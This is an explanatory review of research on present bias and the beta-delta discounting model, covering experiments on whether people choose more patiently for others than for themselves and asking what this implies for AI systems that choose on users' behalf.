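# Choosing more patiently for others than for oneself, and AI systems that choose for their users

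## Present bias, and three ways of choosing on someone's behalf

Intertemporal choice is the study of decisions whose benefits and drawbacks come at different times, such as whether to save or spend, or whether to exercise today or rest. Economists and psychologists have mostly studied people who make these decisions for themselves, but people also make many of them for others. Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026) point out in *I Choose For You* that financial advisers manage roughly $30 trillion in American household assets, doctors choose treatments for patients who defer to them, and parents open investment accounts for children too young to decide. AI delegates, which are AI systems that make or carry out choices on a user's behalf, can now play this role too.

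Many experiments find that people choose more patiently for another person than for themselves, though some find no difference and some find the reverse. If people resist a temptation better when it is not their own, then an AI system, which shares none of its user's temptations, ought to look after the user's long-run plans. Whether this follows depends on what the experiments measured, and they did not all measure the same thing.

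### The standard test and the β-δ model

Patience here means willingness to wait for a larger reward, or to accept something unwelcome now for a later benefit. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to choose between a smaller payment sooner (the smaller-sooner option) and a larger payment later (the larger-later option). In an example from *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2019), a participant might choose between $20 today and $30 in seven days. Participants then make more choices with other sums and delays. The point at which a participant switches between the two options shows how much extra she requires for waiting. Researchers use it to estimate a discount rate, which measures how fast a reward loses value with delay. More than 60% of the 222 publications that Cohen and colleagues found in a search of the field used this kind of task.

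The older economic model assumes that each person discounts future rewards at a constant rate. Every period of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor, δ (delta), which is 1 for someone who does not mind waiting and lower for someone who does. People who discount this way never drop a plan merely because its date has come, but real people do. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018) describes a 1998 experiment in which Read and van Leeuwen let participants choose a snack for the following week, then let them choose again, without warning, when the week was up. Participants chose unhealthy snacks 51% of the time in advance and 83% on the day.

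Present bias means giving extra weight to whatever happens now, so that a person reverses an earlier plan when the moment comes. The most widely used model of it adds one number, β (beta), to the older one:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

U is the value of a course of events as the person judges it now, u₀ is the satisfaction she gets now, u₁ is the satisfaction she gets one period later, and so on. A reward now counts in full. Every later reward is discounted once by a factor of β, however far off it is, and again by a factor of δ for each period of delay. Phelps and Pollak first used the formula in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of the next. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), applied it to conflict within one person.

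Suppose a woman has β = 0.6 and δ = 1, and each dollar gives her one unit of satisfaction. Offered $30 today or $35 in four weeks, she compares 30 with 0.6 × 35 = 21 and takes the $30. If she is instead offered $30 in a year or $35 in a year and four weeks, both payments lie in the future, so she multiplies both by β. She compares 18 with 21 and prefers the $35. Unless she is committed to that choice, she will change it when the year is up, because the $30 will then be immediate and worth 30 to her.

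A β of 0.6 reflects stronger present bias than average. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, pooled 86 studies and put β at about 0.94 for money, after correcting for selective reporting, and at 0.75 for non-monetary rewards. In the example, a reversal requires a β below 30/35, about 0.86. Someone with the average β for money would therefore wait for the $35 on both occasions, while someone with a β of 0.75 would still change her mind.

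The same arithmetic applies to unpleasant tasks, which matters here because some later experiments use work instead of money. Ericson and Laibson's example is a choice between exercise and a nap. Suppose exercise causes 7 units of discomfort immediately and brings 10 units of health later. When the woman with β = 0.6 decides whether to exercise today, she weighs a discomfort of 7 against a benefit of 6, so she naps. When she decides about tomorrow, she discounts the discomfort too, to 4.2, so she plans to exercise.

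### Impatience without present bias

Low patience by itself produces no reversals. A man with β = 1 and a δ of 0.8 for each four weeks values the $35 at $28, so he takes the $30 today, as the woman did. Asked a year ahead, he still takes the $30, because the extra year reduces the value of both options in the same proportion. The woman puts extra weight on payments today, but she is perfectly patient when both payments are in the future.

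Researchers cannot tell these two people apart by asking one question about today. They have to ask at least twice, once with the smaller reward available immediately and once with both rewards in the future. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from more than 2,000 people, estimates a discount rate from a single list of choices but measures present bias as the gap between the answers to two lists.

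This distinction matters for proxy choice, where one person chooses and another bears the consequences. In an experiment reported in *Time Preference and Tax Burden Acceptance* (2026), Rong and colleagues found present bias in the choices people made for themselves but not in those they made for others. Agranov and colleagues found that the most common pattern was less patience for others than for oneself. Both findings can be true, because Agranov and colleagues compared payments today with later payments, which measures overall patience. A chooser could discount another person's future steeply but at a constant rate, and so be impatient on that person's behalf without present bias.

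A researcher who asks both questions on the same day can only predict a reversal, and has to ask again later to observe one. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, did this with first-year students at the University of British Columbia. They chose between $10 (or $100) and a sum paid one week later, first with the sooner payment due immediately and then with it due in four or five weeks. When those weeks had passed, they chose again between the later pair of payments, the sooner of which was now due immediately. More than half kept to their earlier answers. Among those who did not, about half had shown no present bias on the first day, when they treated the near and distant pairs alike. Halevy suggests that some of them had not foreseen how much they would need the cash.

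A person may also change her mind because she has learned something in the meantime. *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* shows that this explanation is hard to rule out. If people have one favourite option and like others less the further they are from it, new information can explain a change of choice unless, for some pair of options, the later ranking is always the opposite of the earlier one. Researchers rarely see such a consistent reversal, so experiments that count broken plans as present bias rely on further assumptions about what participants learned.

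### Money and consumption

β and δ apply to satisfaction, and cash is only a means to it. People can borrow, save and spend at other times, so the date of a payment need not be the date of any enjoyment. Consider the $30 and the $35 again. Someone with a credit card that charges 20% a year, who badly wants to spend $30 tonight, should choose the $35, borrow $30 for four weeks at a cost of about 46 cents, and finish more than $4 ahead. That advice holds however impatient she is. For a person who reasons like this, the choice reflects the interest rate she faces and reveals little about her patience.

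Most researchers have assumed instead that people consume each payment on the day it arrives. Cohen and colleagues found this assumption in nearly 90% of the papers in their search, but it is hard to reconcile with the evidence. In a study by Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales, participants chose between an immediate cheque and a larger one two weeks later. More than half of those who took the immediate cheque left it uncashed for over two weeks. People's answers to money questions also change with inflation and with changes in household income, which should not happen if the answers reflect a fixed trait.

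Present bias shows up more clearly when people experience the reward at a particular time. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger estimated a β of 0.97 for money and 0.89 for tedious work. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) examined 220 estimates and found that the type of reward was the main source of disagreement between studies, though it mattered less after correcting for selective reporting. In the money studies, estimates also varied with how long participants waited for the payment that was supposed to count as "now".

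The money experiments still provide some evidence, because many people take the $30 and so are evidently not doing the credit-card calculation. But what their choice means remains uncertain, and probably more so when the money is for someone else, whose debts and spending plans the chooser may not know.

### The planner and the doer

Thaler and Shefrin (1981), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, gave the two sides of the conflict their usual names, planner and doer. Their working paper of the same title, Shefrin and Thaler (1978), models a person as an organisation with one planner and a series of doers, one for each period. Each doer controls spending in its own period and values only that spending. The planner values what happens in every period but has no direct control over the money. An unrestrained first doer would borrow against all future income and spend everything.

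The planner can prevent this in two ways. It can impose rules, such as a ban on borrowing or an annuity that pays out a fixed amount each period. Or it can change what the doer feels, for instance through guilt, which reduces spending but also makes it less enjoyable. Shefrin and Thaler compare the planner to a bank owner who hires a loan officer as skilled as himself. The owner may still replace the officer's judgement with a fixed scoring rule, because the officer does not keep the profits.

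The terms "planner" and "doer" don't have to mean two separate minds. The planner is the person judging a choice in advance, as the woman did when she preferred $35 a year ahead. The doer is the same person at the moment of acting, when she has $30 in front of her. The β-δ model, unlike Thaler and Shefrin's, has no permanent planner, because anyone at any moment is a doer about today and a planner about next year.

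Shefrin and Thaler saw that siding with the planner needs an argument. A man who prefers fish for dinner when he shops at three o'clock, but meat when dinner comes, has no obvious reason to buy the fish. A man who always orders too much in restaurants, because he is hungry and can smell the kitchen, does have reason to phone in his order at three, since he himself regards his later preference as a mistake. Because a preference for the present isn't always a mistake, Ericson and Laibson avoid the word "bias" for the broader pattern and speak of "present-focused preferences". Some of the causes they list involve no weakness. For example, a participant may take $30 today because she doubts that the experimenter will be around in four weeks.

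People also differ in how well they foresee their own present bias. A sophisticated person expects to be present-biased in the future, while a naive one expects to carry out today's plans. Only someone who at least partly foresees this bias has a reason to want commitment, which means limiting one's later options in advance, whether by locking savings away or by letting somebody else choose.

### Who chooses, and for whom

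Suppose a mother decides whether her adult son will get $30 today or $35 in four weeks. This is proxy choice between people. She will not receive the money, so an immediate reward can tempt her only indirectly. Experiments are needed to measure how much this weakens the temptation.

A person who instructs an AI delegate about her own money is in a different position, because she receives the reward herself and is subject to present bias. Giving the order to a machine may change how she chooses, but she still faces the temptation. The timing of her instruction matters a good deal. If she tells the system in January what to do with a payment due next January, she is choosing as the planner, but if she waits until the day it is due, she is choosing as the doer.

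When the AI system itself picks between the $30 and the $35 for its user, no human makes the choice at that moment. The choice depends on the system's training, its instructions and the information it has about the user, and a β or a δ may not describe that choice well. Researchers have fitted these parameters to AI models, as in *Artificial Finance* (2025), but that paper studies how models answer financial questions, and a model might act differently with a user's money.

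Most of the evidence concerns people who choose for other people, as the mother does. It applies to AI only where the same cause is present. If people are more patient for others because someone else's reward tempts them less, that gives no reason to expect patience from a woman who is instructing an AI about her own $30. Involving an AI may even make people less patient. *Time Is Shrinking in the Eye of AI* (2025) reports that delays feel longer to people, and they behave less patiently, when they know they are dealing with an AI rather than a human, because AI brings fast processing to mind. Applying the findings about human proxies to AI delegates is an inference that needs its own tests.

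## Experiments with money: are people more patient for others?

A researcher studying how patient the mother is on her son's behalf can ask her to choose the $30 or the $35 for him, say which he should take, or predict which he would take. Her answers may differ. She may think that he should wait, know that he wouldn't, and still choose the $30 for him because it is his money. Only the first question asks for a proxy choice, but experimenters have asked all three, and later papers often cite the answers together as findings about deciding for others.

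### Other people and future selves

Much of this research goes back to *Doing Unto Future Selves As You Would Do Unto Others* (2008), in which the psychologists Pronin, Olivola and Kennedy proposed that people treat others much as they treat their own future selves. One of their experiments used a drink instead of money. According to the science magazine Nautilus, they told students that the study was about disgust, and that the more they drank of a mixture of ketchup and soy sauce, the more science would benefit. Students who had to drink it that day committed to two tablespoons. Those who decided for another student, or for themselves the next semester, agreed to an average of half a cup, four times as much.

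Students deciding for their future selves did not spare themselves the larger dose next semester, so caring less about strangers cannot be the whole explanation. The unpleasantness seems to have counted for less whenever the person deciding was not about to experience it.

*Discounting for You, Me and We* (Shapiro, 2010) reports more generally that people's time preferences for others in the present resemble their time preferences for themselves in the future. If so, the woman would treat a stranger's $30 today like her own $30 a year from now, and would wait for the $35. She would choose for the stranger as a planner, even though the stranger could have the money at once.

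### Choosing for a partner and choosing in a group

Shapiro built a model on this idea and tested it with real payments. In the model, people are impatient about their own money over short delays but discount other people's money at a constant rate. They also care somewhat about the others. Together, these assumptions imply that a group can choose more patiently than any of its members would alone.

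When the woman with β = 0.6 chooses only for herself, she takes $30 today, because $35 in four weeks is worth only 21 to her. Suppose she does not discount other people's delays, and gives each other person's money 70% of the weight of her own. If her choice also applies to one partner, payment today is worth 30 + 0.7 × 30 = 51 to her, and payment later is worth 21 + 0.7 × 35 = 45.5, so she still prefers today. In a group of four, the three others have a combined weight of 2.1. Payment today is then worth 30 + 2.1 × 30 = 93, and payment later is worth 21 + 2.1 × 35 = 94.5. She now prefers to wait, although she is as impatient about her own money as before.

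The 176 participants were members of Saath, a microfinance cooperative in Ahmedabad, India, and most were women on low incomes. They chose between a payment of 10 to 100 rupees (about 20 cents to $2) and a larger one that came one or four weeks later. Each participant completed the same eight lists of choices four times: alone for herself, alone for a randomly drawn partner, jointly with that partner, and jointly in a group of four. When deciding jointly, they had to agree on one choice that would apply to all of them. Shapiro drew one choice at random for payment. Staff delivered every payment to the participant's nearest Saath branch, so delayed payments were no harder to collect than immediate ones.

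Participants were very impatient. Their average weekly discount factor was 0.83, so they valued 100 rupees in a week's time at about 83 rupees now. The factor was 0.020 higher when they chose for a partner or in pairs, and 0.035 higher when they chose in groups of four. Someone who valued the 100 rupees at 83 for herself would therefore value it at about 85 for her partner. The result for groups of four is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the result for partners only at the weaker 10% level, and the result for pairs at neither.

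The groups of four made the most patient choices, which does not quite fit the model. In the model, a group's choice is a compromise between each member's impatience for herself and her patience for everyone else, so people deciding only for a partner should be the most patient. The estimates are imprecise enough that the difference could be chance, but talking a choice over might also make people more patient, whoever receives the money.

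Shapiro's evidence on present bias is weaker than the evidence on patience. Every list with an immediate payment had a counterpart with both payments in the future, and participants answered about a third of these pairs inconsistently. In 15% of pairs they were less patient when one payment was immediate, which is present bias, but in 19% they were more patient. Choosing for a partner reduced inconsistency by 2.5 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. It increased patience slightly more when one payment was immediate (0.023) than when both were in the future (0.017). This is what one would expect if an immediate reward tempts people less when it belongs to someone else, but the difference is too small to establish that.

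Each participant also chose for herself, so Shapiro could compare what partners chose for people with what those people would have picked. The two discount factors differed by 0.11 on average, in either direction, which is more than five times the average shift towards patience. A participant who left the choice to her partner was therefore likely to get a noticeably different result from her own choice, but not reliably a more patient one.

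### Experiments that find less patience for others

*Other People's Money* (Vlaev, Wallace and colleagues, 2017) used larger sums and found the reverse. It analysed the choices of 41 students at London universities between payments of up to £24 within two weeks and payments of up to £49 as much as 25 weeks away. Each student made the same 80 choices for herself, for an anonymous man in the room and for an anonymous woman in the room. At the end, a random draw determined whether each student was paid according to one of her own choices or one that another student had made for her.

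The students chose the later payment 80% of the time for themselves and 75% of the time for others. Of the 41 students, 27 discounted more steeply for others than for themselves. The other 14 discounted more steeply for themselves, but the difference was negligible.

Vlaev and colleagues attribute this to caution. Someone choosing for a stranger does not know whether the stranger hates waiting, needs the money this week or is about to leave the country and close his bank account, so the early payment looks like the safe option. As evidence, they compare students by how erratic their choices for others were, which they take as a sign of uncertainty. The more erratic half chose the later payment for others only 68% of the time, compared with 82% for the more consistent half. This evidence is ambiguous, because erratic choosing alone would pull a share of 80% down towards 50%. They reply that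 purely random choices would have produced far steeper discounting than they observed. That rules out pure randomness, but not a mixture of randomness and real preference.

*(Im)patience by Proxy* (de Oliveira, 2020) supports the idea that people choose less patiently when they know nothing about the recipient. In an experiment with work instead of money, it found less patience for others when choosers had no information about them. Vlaev and colleagues also suspect that their students were especially careful because they knew that others were choosing for them, but they could not test this because they had no comparison group in which only one side chose.

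Caring about the recipient does not necessarily make people patient either. In *Time preferences in decisions for others* (2020; published in *Economics Letters* in 2021), Rau had the same participants decide for themselves and for others. They were less patient when their decisions affected other people's payoffs, and the more altruistic participants were more impatient for others. Shapiro's model assumes that someone who cares about a friend wants her to wait for the larger sum, but Rau's altruists seem to have wanted other people to have their money soon.

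### When patience for others costs the chooser something

In most of these experiments, participants lose nothing by choosing carelessly for someone else. To address this problem, Agranov and colleagues recruited 300 American adults online in March 2025 and had them make trade-offs between their own money and a stranger's.

One version of their task is close to the running example. Suppose a participant is indifferent between receiving $15 today and $17.50 in two weeks. The experimenters double both amounts and make a stranger the recipient, so that he might get $30 today or $35 in two weeks. They ask her how much money for herself today she would value as much as the stranger getting the $30, and then ask the same about the $35. If she is as patient for the stranger as for herself, she should name the same amount both times. If she names $10 for his immediate $30 but only $8 for his delayed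 $35, she is less patient for him.

The method also identifies people who put no value on the stranger's money, because they won't give up anything for either payment. If they could choose without giving anything up, they would still have to pick one, and their arbitrary choice would look like a preference.

This method produced the finding, mentioned earlier, that participants were less patient for others than for themselves. Agranov and colleagues also asked the same participants to choose for the stranger at no cost to themselves. Those answers were too noisy to rule out equal patience for self and other. If this holds generally, small experiments with costless choices, which make up most of the literature, will often miss real differences or get their size wrong.

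The costly method may have its own complication, however. A participant who gives up $10 today for a stranger is also deciding how generous to be, and generosity might itself depend on timing. Persson, Tinghög and Västfjäll (2024), in *Intertemporal prosocial behavior*, describe an experiment by Chopra, Falk and Graeber in which people traded off their own money against donations to charity. The timing of the payments affected these trade-offs in a way that people's separately measured discounting for themselves and for others did not explain. Agranov and colleagues may therefore have measured both how patient people are for a stranger and how they feel about paying now for a benefit that the stranger gets later.

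### No clear difference

Ifcher and Zarghamee, in *Behavioral Economic Phenomena in Decision-Making for Others*, found little difference in patience between choices for oneself and choices for others. In 2017, 190 students at Santa Clara University in California made choices for themselves and for an anonymous student in the same session. The 18 tasks covered time, risk, auctions and donations. The lists about time offered $10 or $25 later or smaller sums sooner, and the students knew that they might receive the outcome of any one choice. Across all the tasks, choices for others were mostly indistinguishable from the students' own. The reported exceptions concerned willingness to spend money and the number of uninterpretable answers, not patience. There were weak signs of present bias in choices for oneself and for others.

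When Ifcher and Zarghamee asked students how they had decided for others, 59% described some form of the Golden Rule, such as choosing what they would want for themselves. This and the order of the tasks help explain why students' choices for themselves and for others were so similar. Students who had already chosen for themselves made choices for others that were closer to their own, as if repeating their earlier answers. An experiment in which the same people choose for both themselves and others can therefore understate a real difference. Students also gave more uninterpretable answers when choosing for others, for example by switching back and forth within a list, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the students paid less attention.

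### What someone should do, and what someone would do

Ziegler and Tunney (2012), in *Decisions for Others Become Less Impulsive*, asked 70 British undergraduates 450 questions about hypothetical money, of the form "Should your cousin accept $500 now or wait for $1,000 in six months?" The immediate sum ranged from $1 to $1,000 and the delay from a week to five years. The person in the question was the participant, a parent or sibling, an aunt, uncle, nephew or niece, a cousin, a best friend or a stranger.

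Ziegler and Tunney estimated how steeply each participant discounted for each kind of recipient with the formula

V = A / (1 + kD)

where V is the present value of an amount A that arrives after a delay D, and a higher k means less patience. With a k of 0.01 per day, for instance, $1,000 in 100 days is worth $500 now.

The discount rate was highest when participants answered about themselves. It fell steadily as the recipient became less closely related, but only when the unrelated person was a stranger. When the unrelated person was a best friend, the steady decline disappeared, because participants treated best friends much as they treated themselves. Genetic relatedness is thus a rough proxy for how close people feel, and Ziegler and Tunney do not claim that kinship itself causes the decline.

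The word "should" cannot explain this pattern on its own, since participants answered a "should" question about themselves too. But it does limit what the result means, because participants were judging what is sensible, as a planner would, and nobody received any money as a result. A participant could believe that a stranger should wait six months for $1,000 and still pay the stranger today if they were handling the stranger's real money.

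People's answers can show the opposite pattern when researchers ask them to imagine what somebody else thinks. *Standing in Your Peer's Shoes Hurts Your Feats* (Białaszek, Bakun and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments on perspective-taking, one of which concerned delay. The analysis covered 211 students in Warsaw, who chose between a smaller hypothetical sum now and 5,000 złoty (about $1,400) after a delay of one month to five years. One group chose from their own perspective. Three others imagined what an average student, an expert and an entrepreneur, respectively, would advise them to choose.

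The researchers summarised each person's answers as a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means no discounting. The median was 0.660 for students choosing as themselves and 0.347 for those imagining a fellow student's advice. Expert advice (0.646) and an entrepreneur's advice (0.634) did not differ significantly from the students' own choices. Students seem to have expected their peers, but not people in general, to be impatient.

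The imagined money belonged to the participant, and the question was about an adviser's opinion, so this is not evidence that people choose impatiently for others. Białaszek and colleagues contrast their question with Ziegler and Tunney's, and suggest that people give more patient answers when asked what someone should do because they regard self-control as a virtue.

Predicting what another person would do is different from choosing for them. Fedyk (2018), as summarised by Ifcher and Zarghamee, asked people about their own and others' behaviour and found that they predicted other people's present bias correctly but underestimated their own. A mother might therefore know quite well that her son will take the $30. Whether she chooses it for him depends on whether she thinks she should do what he would do or what is good for him.

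### Comparing the results

| Experiment | Question | Recipient | Money | Result compared with choices for oneself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapiro | Choose for her | Randomly drawn partner, whom about half had met before | Real, from 10 rupees | More patient: weekly discount factor 0.020 higher |
| Vlaev and colleagues | Choose for her | Anonymous student, also choosing for others | Real, up to £49 | Less patient: later payment 75% of the time, against 80% |
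| Rau | Choose for her | Other people | Real | Less patient, especially among altruists |
| Agranov and colleagues | Give up own money for her payment | Stranger | Real | Less patient; no clear difference when choosing was free |
| Ifcher and Zarghamee | Choose for her | Anonymous student | Real, up to $25 | No clear difference |
| Wang and colleagues | Choose for her | Stranger or close friend | Small gifts for taking part | Less patient for a stranger: immediate payment 53% of the time, against 47%; no difference for a friend |
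| Ziegler and Tunney | What should she choose? | Relatives, best friend or stranger | Hypothetical $1,000 | More patient, most of all for strangers; best friends much like oneself |
| Białaszek and colleagues | What would an average student advise you? | The participant | Hypothetical 5,000 złoty | Less patient: 0.347 against 0.660 on a scale where 1 is no discounting |

Among the five experiments that paid participants according to their choices, only Shapiro's found more patience for others, and the effect was small. Albrecht and colleagues also found more patience for others, in a brain-imaging experiment. Persson and colleagues review research on time and choices that affect other people, but they discuss each study separately and do not calculate an average difference between choices for oneself and for others. They describe the field as new and lacking an established framework. An average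 over the table would be hard to interpret because it would combine people's choices with their judgements of what is sensible and their guesses about what others think.

The recipient's identity explains some of the differences among the results. In *Making decisions for oneself and others*, Wang, Hao and colleagues had 71 Chinese students choose for themselves, for a close friend and for a complete stranger. The students chose the immediate payment 53% of the time for the stranger, 47% for themselves and 46% for the friend. The researchers had expected more patience for others, as Ziegler and Tunney had found. They had selected students with especially high or low scores on a personality questionnaire, so the exact percentages may not hold for students in general.

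Ziegler and Tunney's participants and Wang and colleagues' students differed in how they chose for strangers, but both groups chose for friends much as they did for themselves. Similarly, Shapiro found a smaller gap between choices for oneself and for a partner among participants who already knew their partner. These participants also tended to choose something closer to what the partner chose for herself, though Shapiro notes that friends may simply have similar preferences.

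Greater social distance from the recipient therefore seems to make people's choices for others differ more from their choices for themselves, but the difference can go in either direction. If a stranger's reward is less tempting, people should choose more patiently for strangers than for themselves, but Wang and colleagues' students chose less patiently for strangers. Uncertainty about what a stranger needs could explain the students' impatience, but then it is unclear why Ziegler and Tunney's participants, who knew no more about the strangers they imagined, thought those strangers should wait.

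## Experiments with work, waiting and food

Work, free time and snacks avoid much of the trouble with using money to test patience, because people experience them at a particular moment. Experiments with them have produced mixed results, and several contradict the idea that people resist temptation better for others than for themselves.

### Dividing work between today and later

When the outcome is unpleasant work, impatience means putting it off. De Oliveira and Jacobson asked 220 students at the University of Massachusetts how much of a tedious job to do immediately and how much to do six weeks later. The job was to copy passages about the history of Oregon's highways, and the software rejected any copy with a mistake. Students could copy as little as they liked, but they had to sit at their desks without their phones until the time was up. They had to attend both sessions, and all who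 did received the same pay.

In each decision, a student could assign up to 60 minutes of work to the first session. Each of those minutes reduced the work in the second session by a fixed amount, which ranged from half a minute to four minutes. If each minute saved two, for instance, a student who did nothing today would have to work for 120 minutes in six weeks, while one who worked for 40 minutes today would have to work for another 40 then.

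Each student made ten of these decisions for herself and ten for another student, who was also choosing for her. The students came to the laboratory in pairs of friends, and half chose for their friend and half for a stranger. At the end, the experimenters drew one of the 20 decisions, and all the students in the session had to carry it out. De Oliveira and Jacobson used work rather than money partly because friends could have shared money afterwards, and so might have picked whichever option paid more in total.

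The students were not impatient about their own work. When a minute today saved exactly one minute later, they assigned about 39 of the 60 minutes to the first session, perhaps because they did not know how busy they would be in six weeks. But students who knew nothing about the recipient's patience postponed more of the recipient's work than of their own, assigning 2.1 fewer minutes to the first session on average over all ten rates. The gap was 1.4 minutes for friends and 2.8 minutes for strangers. Only the gap for strangers is significant at the 5% level, and the two gaps do not differ significantly. Social distance may increase the effect, but this experiment does not establish that.

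Before choosing, half of the students, who took part in a later term, saw how the recipient had rated his own patience on a five-point scale from "very patient" to "very impatient". In this group the gap for friends fell to almost nothing, while the gap for strangers fell only from 2.8 minutes to 2.5.

De Oliveira and Jacobson conclude that the students tried to choose what the recipient would have chosen, but wrongly believed that others were less patient than themselves. Among students without information, 34% rated their friend as less patient than themselves and 22% as more patient. A wish to correct other people's procrastination cannot explain the result, because students with that aim would have moved the work earlier.

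The evidence about information is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The change for friends is small enough to be due to chance. The content of the information also seems to have made no difference, since the recipients' ratings did not predict what students chose for them. The ratings may have helped, if at all, by prompting students to think about a particular friend instead of people in general.

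### Choosing in advance and choosing on the day

De Oliveira and Jacobson always offered a choice between working today and working later, so they measured overall patience and could not isolate present bias. In *Is Generosity Time-Inconsistent?*, Kölle and Wenner (2021) asked people the same questions twice, a week apart. They ran the experiment with 110 participants in Cologne and then repeated it with another 130.

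The work was turning eight-letter words into numbers with a code that changed after every word. Each word took a little over half a minute. In week 1, participants divided a batch of words between week 2 and week 3, once for themselves and once for another participant. In week 2, when the first part of the work was due immediately, they made the same decisions again without a reminder of their earlier answers. A random draw then selected one decision from either week to be carried out. Kölle and Wenner, like Halevy, could therefore observe people changing their plans.

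When participants chose for themselves in week 1, they assigned an average of 23.85 words to the earlier date. When that date arrived, they assigned only 22.73, a statistically significant drop equal to about 40 seconds of work. When they chose for someone else, the average fell only from 23.35 to 23.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. In the β-δ model, β was about 0.91 for their own work and 0.97 for another person's. Only the first is reliably below 1, and the two differ reliably from each other.

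Participants varied a good deal around these averages. Kölle and Wenner classified 47% of them as present-biased for themselves and 39% as present-biased for others. In each case, roughly three in ten did the opposite, assigning more work to the earlier date once it had arrived. Participants who were more present-biased about their own work also tended to be somewhat more present-biased for others.

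These results are compatible with the greater impatience for others that de Oliveira and Jacobson found. Kölle and Wenner's estimates can illustrate why. In one version of their analysis, the weekly δ is 1.026 for a participant's own work and 0.972 for another person's. On the day itself, a participant gives work due in a week a weight of β × δ, compared with 1 for work due now:

- for her own work, 0.916 × 1.026 ≈ 0.94
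- for the other person's work, 0.969 × 0.972 ≈ 0.94

She is equally patient in both cases, although she is present-biased only about her own work. Suppose the delay is six weeks, as in de Oliveira and Jacobson's experiment, so that β still applies once but δ applies six times. The weight she puts on later work becomes about 1.07 for her own and 0.82 for the other person's. Later work then seems less of a burden when it is his, so she postpones more of it for him than for herself, which makes her less patient on his behalf even though she is also less present-biased.

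This is only an illustration, because the estimates of δ are mostly indistinguishable from 1 and Kölle and Wenner advise caution about them.

Kölle and Wenner offer two explanations for the missing present bias. Participants may have wrongly assumed that other people stick to their plans. Or they may have known that others would be tempted to put the work off, but still chosen what they thought was right for those people. Kölle and Wenner lean towards the second, because Fedyk found that people predict other people's present bias fairly accurately. On that reading, participants acted as planners for someone else. De Oliveira and Jacobson's students, by contrast, were supposedly trying to choose as the recipient would have. Both accounts are inferred from people's choices and their beliefs about others, so the disagreement about motives remains open.

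The difference between self and other also disappeared when participants had to divide the work between themselves and the other person, with β close to 1 for both. Kölle and Wenner found that a participant's present bias when choosing only for herself barely predicted her present bias when weighing her own work against someone else's. This suggests that the method of Agranov and colleagues, in which choosers have something to lose, may not capture how people choose for others when they have nothing to lose.

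### One day off tomorrow or two days off next week

*Effects of self–other decision‐making on time‐based intertemporal choice* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) used free time as the reward. In the first of three experiments, 95 students at Shandong Normal University in China imagined that they, or a friend, had been studying hard and that a classmate had suggested an activity to help everyone relax. They chose, for themselves or for the friend, between a one-day activity tomorrow and a two-day activity in a week. The one-day activity was chosen by 15 of the 45 students who chose for themselves and 30 of the 50 who chose for a friend.

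The second experiment, with 102 students, added a scenario about athletes in training who could travel for one day tomorrow or for two days in a week's time. Students again leaned more towards the sooner option for a friend than for themselves.

Impatience probably doesn't explain this result, which Zhao and colleagues describe as a preference for the smaller-sooner option. In a test of patience, the later option has to be better apart from the delay, because otherwise there is no reason to wait for it. Students in the second experiment rated each option from −3, a large loss, to 3, a large gain. Those choosing for a friend rated two days off lower than one, with averages of 0.67 and 1.18.

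Those students may even have been thinking further ahead. In the third experiment, students who chose for a friend considered study and training more important than the activity or the trip, while students who chose for themselves saw no clear difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people choosing for others notice what the time off would displace, such as the two days of study lost to a two-day trip. On this account, students chose the sooner option for the friend because it was shorter. The sooner option was always the shorter one, so the experiment cannot show which feature mattered.

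Only the third experiment included a real choice. After the imaginary scenarios, 206 students chose for themselves between a 15-minute break in that day's class and a 30-minute break in the following week's. Of those who had earlier chosen for themselves, 24% took the shorter, immediate break, compared with 38% of those who had chosen for a friend. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a lasting effect of having thought about a friend's time. However, they had assigned one whole class to each condition, so the two classes may already have differed. None of the three experiments shows what people do when they actually control someone else's time, because no student's decision affected another person's real free time.

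### Letting others start eating

In *Wait or Eat?*, Paley, Scopelliti and Steinmetz (2025) asked people to imagine a restaurant meal at which one person's food arrives first. In one experiment, 298 Americans answered on a scale from 1 (definitely wait) to 7 (definitely start eating). The average was 2.34 when their own food had come first and 4.70 when their friend's had.

People thus hold themselves to a rule that they are happy to waive for a friend. According to Paley and colleagues, this is because someone with a full plate knows how awkward she would feel eating alone but does not fully imagine her friend feeling the same way. Asking participants to take the friend's perspective reduced the difference but did not remove it. The difference also remained when the person without food explicitly encouraged the other to begin.

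Waiting here is a matter of manners and does not earn the diner a larger meal, so the result is little evidence about the kind of patience involved in choosing between $30 and $35. It does show that people may recommend immediate enjoyment to others for reasons unrelated to temptation, which matters for interpreting the snack experiments.

### Treats for friends

In a series of six experiments, Laran (2010), in *Goal Management in Sequential Choices*, found that people chose healthier food for themselves than for their friends. An unhealthy snack gives pleasure now but does some harm to health later, so we would expect the opposite result if other people's temptations affected us less than our own.

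In one of Laran's experiments, described in the press release *Apples for me, Doritos for you* (2010), participants made four choices in a row from 16 snacks. Some were healthy, such as raisins and celery sticks, and others were indulgent, such as chocolate bars and doughnuts. Participants who chose for themselves picked a mixture of the two, while those who chose for a friend picked mostly indulgent snacks. Laran also found that shoppers leaving a supermarket had bought more indulgent items for family, friends and roommates than for themselves.

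Laran's explanation depends on people making several choices in a row. People choosing for themselves balance several goals, so they follow a doughnut with celery. When they choose for a friend, they concentrate on giving pleasure and do not compensate for earlier treats. In support of this, Laran found that participants made more balanced choices for others after a reminder about health. Lu, Liu and Fang point out in *Hedonic products for you, utilitarian products for me* (2016) that Laran found no difference on the first choice in the laboratory. The gap came from people making up for their own earlier indulgence, so a researcher who offers a single snack could miss the effect.

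The friend may not end up worse off. Someone choosing for a friend sees only four snacks and, unlike when she chooses for herself, doesn't know what else the friend will eat that day. She may reasonably leave it to the friend to eat sensibly at dinner.

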